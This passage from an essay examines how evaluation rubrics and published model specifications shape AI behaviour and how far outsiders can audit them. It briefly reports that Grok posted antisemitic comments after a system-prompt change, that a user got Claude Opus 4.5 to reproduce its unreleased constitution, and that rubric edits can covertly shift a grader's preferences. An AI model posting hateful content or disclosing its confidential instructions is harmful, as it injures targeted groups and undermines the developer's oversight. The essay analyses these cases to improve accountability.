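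These rules make grading more reliable, but they also favor criteria that are easy to agree on. Such a review will keep "Cites the correct statute" but may drop "Recognizes that the client would rather settle than win," even if a good lawyer would care more about the second. A rubric can therefore lose its most important judgments without anyone lobbying against them.

Some clients accept a task only if current models do badly on it. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, kept a clinical task only if three leading models averaged below 0.60. This rule makes sense for finding weaknesses, but a writer can satisfy it either by finding something important that the models get wrong or by making the rubric stricter. If a model meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria, it scores 0.70 and the task is rejected. If the writer adds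 two obscure criteria that the model misses, the score falls to 7/12, or 0.58, and the task qualifies.

Nothing suggests that the clinicians in this study padded their rubrics, and a second clinician checked each one for poor weights and missing criteria. No model met more than 42% of the criteria with the highest weight, but the score threshold would probably have excluded any task on which models did well on those criteria. The five tasks are therefore weak evidence of how often models miss critical points in ordinary cases.

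The temptation to pad rubrics may grow as models improve. *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, in The Information, reports that one linguistics expert used to find three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 couldn't do, but only one or two for GPT-5. A client could reduce the temptation by paying experts for the time they spend looking for such tasks, even if they find none, and by having a reviewer who hasn't seen the scores judge whether each criterion matters.

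In *FinProBench*, the rubrics for individual tasks have to give an expert's work a meaningfully different score from weaker or model-written versions, which could favor people over models. Its main comparison of people and models therefore uses more general rubrics for each professional role, which don't assume that the expert's work is better.

### How far outsiders can check written criteria

There is a good case that written criteria make influence easier to resist. Shan and Shao stress that rubrics divide an evaluation into parts people can interpret and audit. If a thousand raters each slightly prefer one party's phrasing, a critic has no written sentence to object to. With xAI's samples, by contrast, readers can see that the company objected to the word "however" and argue about whether it was right.

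The instructions at xAI, Apple and Meta became public only because someone leaked them. After the Meta story, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called such documents some of the best documentation of how these systems should behave, and wished that AI companies would disclose more. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) points out that Google's guidelines for search raters also kept leaking until the company began to publish them.

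Some developers now publish broad specifications of how their models should behave. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024 and argues that this gives people "something concrete to examine, question, and improve." For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and changed it in response to some of the disagreements. This gave people outside the company a real opportunity to contest the criteria, although OpenAI still chose which changes to adopt.

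Anthropic's constitution is more explicitly connected to training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays "a crucial role" in the training process and directly shapes Claude's behavior. The document names its main authors, and Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers in its acknowledgments. Scholars have examined it in detail, including Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. The constitution also leaked before its official release, when a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a version of the text. Anthropic confirmed that the version was genuine, then published the full document.

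However, a reader of a specification can learn that a developer values both honesty and kindness without learning that a rubric gives honesty a weight of 2 and kindness a weight of 6. Two developers could publish the same specification and train quite different models. To find a bias, outsiders would also need the criteria, the weights, the instructions to rubric authors and at least a sample of the prompts.

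*SpecEval* (2025) cites an earlier survey in which 12 of 14 developers disclosed what behavior they permitted or prohibited and eight disclosed whether they enforced those policies, but few published detailed specifications. Developers may fear that a precise public promise will make them easier to sue. A better reason to keep exact rubrics private is that competitors can more easily train on a published test. Developers could still publish rubrics after a delay, or let reviewers read current ones in confidence.

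A record of changes is especially useful because a single version doesn't show what the author deleted. Meta declined to release its revised standards, and outsiders can't check Transperfect's statement that none of the 70 updates changed any policy. xAI, by contrast, had made Grok's system prompt public. In July 2025, xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and Grok then posted antisemitic comments. Because the prompt was public, Czopek (2025) could report in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* what had changed and when. Users also objected to a new instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*.

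xAI then tested the prompt's wording to find the lines responsible and published the result, which Willison (2025) reproduced. One of them told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. Few reviewers would have objected to that line, so being able to read an instruction isn't the same as being able to predict its effects. Rubrics present a similar difficulty, since Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that edits can pass standard benchmark checks and still shift a grader's preferences elsewhere. Testing a suspect criterion is also much harder than testing a line in a prompt, because someone may have to train the model again without it.

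Outside review works best when reviewers can demand documents. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers on what they disclose. For one question in its *xAI Transparency Report*, about how xAI uses customer data in training, the reviewers had only a privacy policy, which contained no direct answer. After the Reuters story, Senator Hawley (2025) asked Meta for every draft and marked-up version of its standards, the guidelines for its evaluators and the names of those who had approved the policies. Such records could show when a rule changed and who could have stopped it. But a senator also has political interests, and a demand made after a scandal comes too late to prevent the harm.

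Developers could prevent some of this influence by separating the people who write criteria from the people responsible for a product's success. At Meta, public policy staff helped approve the standards, and such staff usually deal with the politicians who might want the standards changed. But policy staff may know things that rubric authors need, such as what the law requires. A developer can let them submit that information in writing and leave the decision to authors whose pay doesn't depend on sales, usage or the model's score. The record of submissions would then show who had asked for each change.
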